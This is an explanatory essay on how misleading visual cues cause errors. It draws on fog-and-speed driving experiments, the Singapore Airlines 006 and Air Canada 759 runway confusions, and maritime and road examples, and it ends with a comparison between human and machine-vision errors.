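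The table gives averages over the three speeds. In the middle column, a lower figure means the scene looked faster, because it needed less speed to match the clear scene.

| Visibility | Speed that matched the clear scene | Speed people drove |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65.0 km/h | 85.1 km/h |
| Moderate fog | 54.7 km/h | 77.3 km/h |
| Severe fog | 41.7 km/h | 70.9 km/h |
| Moderate uniform fading | 95.5 km/h | 93.6 km/h |
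| Severe uniform fading | 95.2 km/h | 101.3 km/h |

Fog made the scene seem to move faster and people drove more slowly, while uniform fading made it seem to move more slowly and people drove faster. Overall contrast was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from where in the scene the contrast remained.

The geometry of a road helps explain this. If a driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road and the car is travelling at 60 km/h, a mark on the road 10 metres ahead moves through the field of view at about 11 degrees per second, and one 50 metres ahead at about half a degree per second. Fog hides the slow, distant marks near the centre of the view but leaves the fast, nearby marks around the edges visible.

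To test this explanation, Pretto and colleagues invented an "anti-fog" that hid nearby things more than distant ones. Ten more drivers compared it with ordinary fog. A foggy scene moving at only 47.7 km/h looked as fast as a clear one moving at about 60 km/h, but a scene in anti-fog had to move at 121.6 km/h to look that fast. When the same people drove, they averaged 67.9 km/h in clear conditions, 53.1 in fog and 104.4 in anti-fog.

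These experiments contradict the claim that low contrast always makes driving look slower, but they do not show that drivers slow down enough. At 70.9 km/h, the average speed in severe fog, a car needs about 82 metres to stop, assuming the same reaction time and braking as before. Culham (2012), in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog*, cites statistics suggesting that fog doubles the risk of an accident, and recalls an 87-vehicle pile-up on a foggy Canadian motorway in 1999.

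*The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* (2021) reports that people overestimate distances in fog and that drivers follow one another more closely. Overestimating the distance to the car ahead may be part of the reason drivers follow more closely, and it could cancel out the benefit of a lower speed.

The simulated roads also had only grass beside them, a limitation discussed in the peer review of *Foggy perception slows us down*. Pretto and colleagues left out trees and signs so that drivers would not slow down for fear of hitting something or use landmarks to judge speed. Real drivers have obstacles to avoid, landmarks to judge speed by, and a speedometer.

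The same distinction matters when testing cameras. Reducing contrast equally across a whole image simulates a misted windscreen, so the results may not hold in fog.

### Singapore Airlines Flight 006

On the night of 31 October 2000, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 747 was taxiing in heavy rain at Taiwan's Chiang Kai-shek Airport as a typhoon approached. The controller had cleared it to take off from runway 05L, but the pilots turned onto 05R, a parallel runway partly closed for construction. During the take-off run, the plane struck equipment and concrete barriers. Of the 179 people on board, 83 died. Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council published its findings in *Crashed on a Partially Closed Runway During Takeoff, Singapore Airlines Flight 006* (2002).

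The pilots knew about the closure. To reach 05L, they had to make a right-angle turn, cross the end of 05R and continue for about another 200 metres. Green lights in the pavement marked both this route and a curve that led onto 05R, which aircraft could still use for taxiing. The lights on the curve were closely spaced and easy to see, but the straight route had only 4 lights on a stretch that should have had 16. The captain expected the green lights to take him to the departure runway, and he followed the curve.

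Once on 05R, the crew could have noticed several differences from 05L. The centreline lights were green, whereas a runway's are white. The pavement was 45 metres wide instead of 60, and it lacked the bright lights that mark the landing area of 05L. Its edge lights were probably off, though investigators could not be certain. The pilots still described what they saw as a "normal picture" of a runway.

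The aircraft's para-visual display also gave evidence of the error. The display uses a radio signal from the selected runway to help pilots follow the centreline in poor visibility, and it remained shuttered because the aircraft was on the wrong runway. The first officer mentioned this during the turn, when a shuttered display could have meant only that the aircraft had not yet lined up. The captain replied, "never mind, we can see the runway", and nobody raised it again after the turn.

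The Aviation Safety Council suggests that the crew was affected by confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits a belief and discount evidence that does not. The captain also took the timing of the take-off clearance as a sign that the controller could see the aircraft in the right place. But a controller who merely assumed that the aircraft was approaching 05L would have given the same clearance. The clearance therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 in Bayes' rule, and should hardly have changed the captain's confidence.

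Eight days earlier, the captain of a cargo aircraft had faced almost the same choice on a rainy night. He felt drawn to 05R because it was brightly lit, but rejected it because it was too narrow, had green centreline lights and lacked the landing-area lights.

### Air Canada Flight 759

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 was approaching San Francisco with 140 people on board. The sky was clear and visibility was 16 kilometres. A controller had cleared the crew to land on runway 28R, the right-hand of two parallel runways, but they lined up with a taxiway to its right, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The A320 flew over the first at about 30 metres and descended to about 18 metres over the second before it began to climb.

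According to the NTSB's *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), the crew expected to see two lit runways and to land on the right-hand one. The airport had closed the left-hand runway for construction and turned off its lights. The captain therefore mistook the right-hand runway for the left-hand one and the taxiway for the right-hand runway.

The waiting aircraft made the taxiway look more like a runway. Their lights formed a straight line, and two of the aircraft had wingspans of about 61 metres, the same as the runway's width, so their wingtip lights resembled runway edge lights. Both pilots later remembered seeing green centreline lights, which should have identified the surface as a taxiway.

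The crew had received notice of the closure twice, but both notices were easy to overlook. One was on page 8 of a 27-page flight package, and the other was in the middle of a 14-line message in capital letters. The first officer also forgot to tune the radio guidance for the runway, and the captain did not catch the mistake. This was the only approach in the airline's A320 database that required pilots to tune it by hand.

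At about 90 metres, the crew told the controller they could see lights across the runway and asked whether they could land. The controller checked runway 28R and correctly answered that it was empty. This could not resolve the confusion, because the pavement ahead of the aircraft was not 28R. The crew started to abandon the landing 20 seconds after asking, when they were only 27 metres above the ground.

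The crew of a Delta Air Lines flight that landed four minutes earlier had also thought that the taxiway might be a runway, but they checked their position against the aircraft's navigation guidance. At about 90 metres, they saw "28R" painted on the pavement.

### Separating the causes

Poor visibility alone does not explain either case.

| | Singapore Airlines 006 | Air Canada 759 |
|---|---|---|
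| Visibility | Darkness and heavy rain, with a reported visual range of 450 metres along 05L | Clear night, 16 kilometres |
| Lighting | Bright route to the wrong runway, sparse route to the right one | Parallel runway dark, aircraft lights on the taxiway |
| Expectation | The green lights lead to the departure runway | Two lit runways, with the landing on the right-hand one |
| Procedure | Nobody confirmed the runway or resolved the blank display | Nobody recalled the closure or tuned the radio guidance |

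In the Singapore Airlines case, the Aviation Safety Council found that rain and darkness made lights and signs harder to see but did not prevent the crew from seeing them. The bad weather also occupied the crew's attention, because they were checking the crosswind and wanted to leave before the typhoon arrived. In San Francisco, clear weather may even have removed a useful cue, because controllers normally left the flashing lights that lead towards the runway off on clear nights. The Delta captain thought these lights would have made the runway easier to identify.

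The lighting seems to have contributed to the mistakes, since the cargo captain and the Delta crew both had to overcome a misleading impression. But it did not make the errors inevitable. The cargo captain rejected 05R, and nine aircraft landed safely on 28R after the runway beside it closed.

A pilot can reasonably keep a strong expectation after seeing one contrary cue. Suppose a pilot begins with odds of 999 to 1 that the pavement ahead is the assigned runway, and green centreline lights are 100 times as likely on any other surface. Seeing them lowers the odds to about 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance that it is the right runway. If the pilot then notices that landing-area lights are missing, and this is independent evidence that is 20 times as likely on another surface, the chance falls to 33 per cent. The cargo captain rejected 05R after noticing three cues that conflicted with it being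 the right runway.

A 9 per cent chance of being on the wrong runway is still far too high for take-off. A crew that weighed the evidence in this way would stop and check after noticing the green lights, so the error seems to involve more than a reasonable prior. The pilots either missed the conflicting evidence or did not treat it as important.

Fatigue may have made this worse for the Air Canada crew. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, and it was nearly 3 a.m. by the crew's body clocks. The NTSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed to the mistake and delayed the crew's decision to abandon the landing. Investigators could not tell what role distraction and workload had played because the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only about two hours of sound, had recorded over the approach before senior Air Canada officials learned how serious the incident was.

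Investigators can also disagree about which causes matter most. Seven of the Aviation Safety Council's eight findings on the probable cause of the Singapore Airlines crash concerned the pilots, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2002). The council listed the airport's deficiencies separately, as risks, but Singapore's transport ministry argued that they belonged among the probable causes. The Singapore Government called the accident a symptom of a worldwide problem of confusion between runways and taxiways.

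Singapore had a reasonable point, because the cargo captain's experience showed that the layout could mislead another pilot. Still, better lights might not have prevented the crash. The council thought they would have made the crew more likely to notice 05L, but it did not think their absence was enough to explain the error.

### A lighthouse, tail lights and a row of trees

Sailors can mistake one real navigation light for another. In September 1846, the steamship *Great Britain* ran aground in Dundrum Bay, on the Irish coast, on the first night of a voyage from Liverpool to New York. The usual explanation is that Captain James Hosken mistook the lighthouse at St John's Point for the one on the Calf of Man, an island more than 50 kilometres away. The St John's Point light was only two years old and did not appear on his chart.

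The intended cue was the Calf of Man light, and the lookalike was a working lighthouse. The chart made the mistake harder to correct, because a navigator who believes there is only one lighthouse in the area has no other explanation for a light, even if its position seems slightly wrong.

On a foggy road, a driver who cannot see the lane lines may follow the tail lights of the car in front. This works until the leading driver takes an exit or pulls onto the hard shoulder, when the driver behind may follow. Tail lights can also mislead drivers about distance. Two lamps 0.75 metres apart on a small vehicle 25 metres away have the same apparent spacing as lamps 1.5 metres apart on a car 50 metres away. A driver who mistakes the small vehicle for an ordinary car would think it is twice as far away as it is.

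If a row of trees usually runs beside the road but continues straight where the road bends, a driver who can see only the trees may expect the road to go straight too. The tree line is a context cue. It may follow the route of an older road, much as a ghost marking follows an older lane.

It is hard to tell how many crashes such cues cause, because a car that leaves the road at a bend may follow the same path whether the driver was watching the trees, misjudging the speed or falling asleep.

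### How people guard against confusable signals

One remedy is to make signals distinctive. Lighthouses flash in set patterns, which navigators can time and compare with a list. Rhythm is especially useful in fog, which can dim a light or change its apparent colour without changing the interval between flashes. But the list must be current, and a wave or a patch of fog can hide a flash and create a false rhythm.

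Airports use colour similarly, with white lights along most of a runway's centreline and green ones along a taxiway's. Both crews saw green lights and continued, so a distinctive colour helps only if people act on it. People can also misperceive the colour. In December 2017, a Horizon Air crew landed on a taxiway in Pullman, Washington, beside a runway whose lights were out of service. According to the NTSB, the crew mistook the taxiway's blue edge lights for dim white runway lights.

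Pilots also learn to trust instruments over their senses. An artificial horizon works in cloud because it does not depend on the view outside. But pilots still have to select the right instrument and treat a conflict between it and what they see as a reason to stop. Singapore Airlines had no procedure for using the para-visual display to confirm the runway, although an approved supplement to the aircraft's manual described this use. The Aviation Safety Council recommended that the airline add this check to its procedures, along with a formal step for identifying the runway before take-off.

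People notice a new signal more readily than a missing one, so a spoken alert is harder to overlook than a blank display. According to a simulation for the NTSB, a landing-alert system would have announced "Caution Taxiway" to the Air Canada crew at a height of about 72 metres, about 15 seconds before they began to abandon the landing. The NTSB recommended that the US aviation regulator require systems that warn pilots landing at major airports when they are not aligned with a runway.

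Cross-checks by a crew need independent sources, as comparisons between sensors do. The Delta pilots compared the view outside with navigation guidance. The Air Canada captain lined up the aircraft while the first officer was setting instruments, and the first officer then looked up and assumed that the captain had chosen the right surface. For much of the approach, only the captain was judging the alignment. Such checks are more independent when each pilot identifies the runway separately, for example from its painted number and the aircraft's heading.

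Minimum visibility rules stop pilots from taking off or landing when they cannot see enough to control the aircraft safely. The rules cannot ensure that the runway in view is the right one, and no such limit would have stopped the Air Canada approach, because the night was clear.

Other limits can give a crew time to think. Singapore Airlines allowed a 747 to take off in a crosswind of up to 30 knots on a wet runway, but only 15 knots if the runway had standing water more than 1 millimetre deep. The crew treated the runway as only wet, but the Aviation Safety Council concluded that they should have used the 15-knot limit. The captain of another 747, which took off 16 minutes earlier, had used that limit and waited for the wind to drop. Waiting might have given the Singapore Airlines crew time to notice where they were.

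### How human errors compare with those of machines

The Singapore Airlines captain followed the more visible row of lights, much as a lane detector may follow the more visible stripe. The Air Canada crew's mistake resembles that of a vision-language model that fills in part of a scene from expectation. When evidence is weak, both people and machines can rely more on another cue, as reliability weighting predicts, but the Air Canada case shows that expectations can also mislead people when visibility is good.

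People and vision systems may make similar errors for different reasons. A pilot can form an expectation from a single conversation or a notice about tonight's runway closure, whereas a trained network may have learned its expectation from thousands of images. The network cannot use a closure notice unless its designers have built a way to enter one.

People can also doubt a judgment before they know what is wrong with it. The Air Canada first officer felt that "something was not right", and the crew asked the controller for help. A driver can slow down, lower a window to listen for traffic or get out and look, while a machine has only the options its designers built in.

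People may not use these options. The Singapore Airlines crew could have stopped on the runway and compared its number with their clearance, but they felt no need to. Machines have an advantage because they do not get tired or skip a programmed check to save time. But repeating a check does not help if it relies on the same misleading cue as the original answer.

Accident reports cannot show whether people or machines make these mistakes more often. Investigators study flights that went wrong, and most crews who notice an error in time never appear in a report. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by giving pilots and a vision system the same simulated approaches, some with a closed runway and a brightly lit taxiway. They could vary the fog and record how often each chose the taxiway, asked for more information or abandoned the landing.
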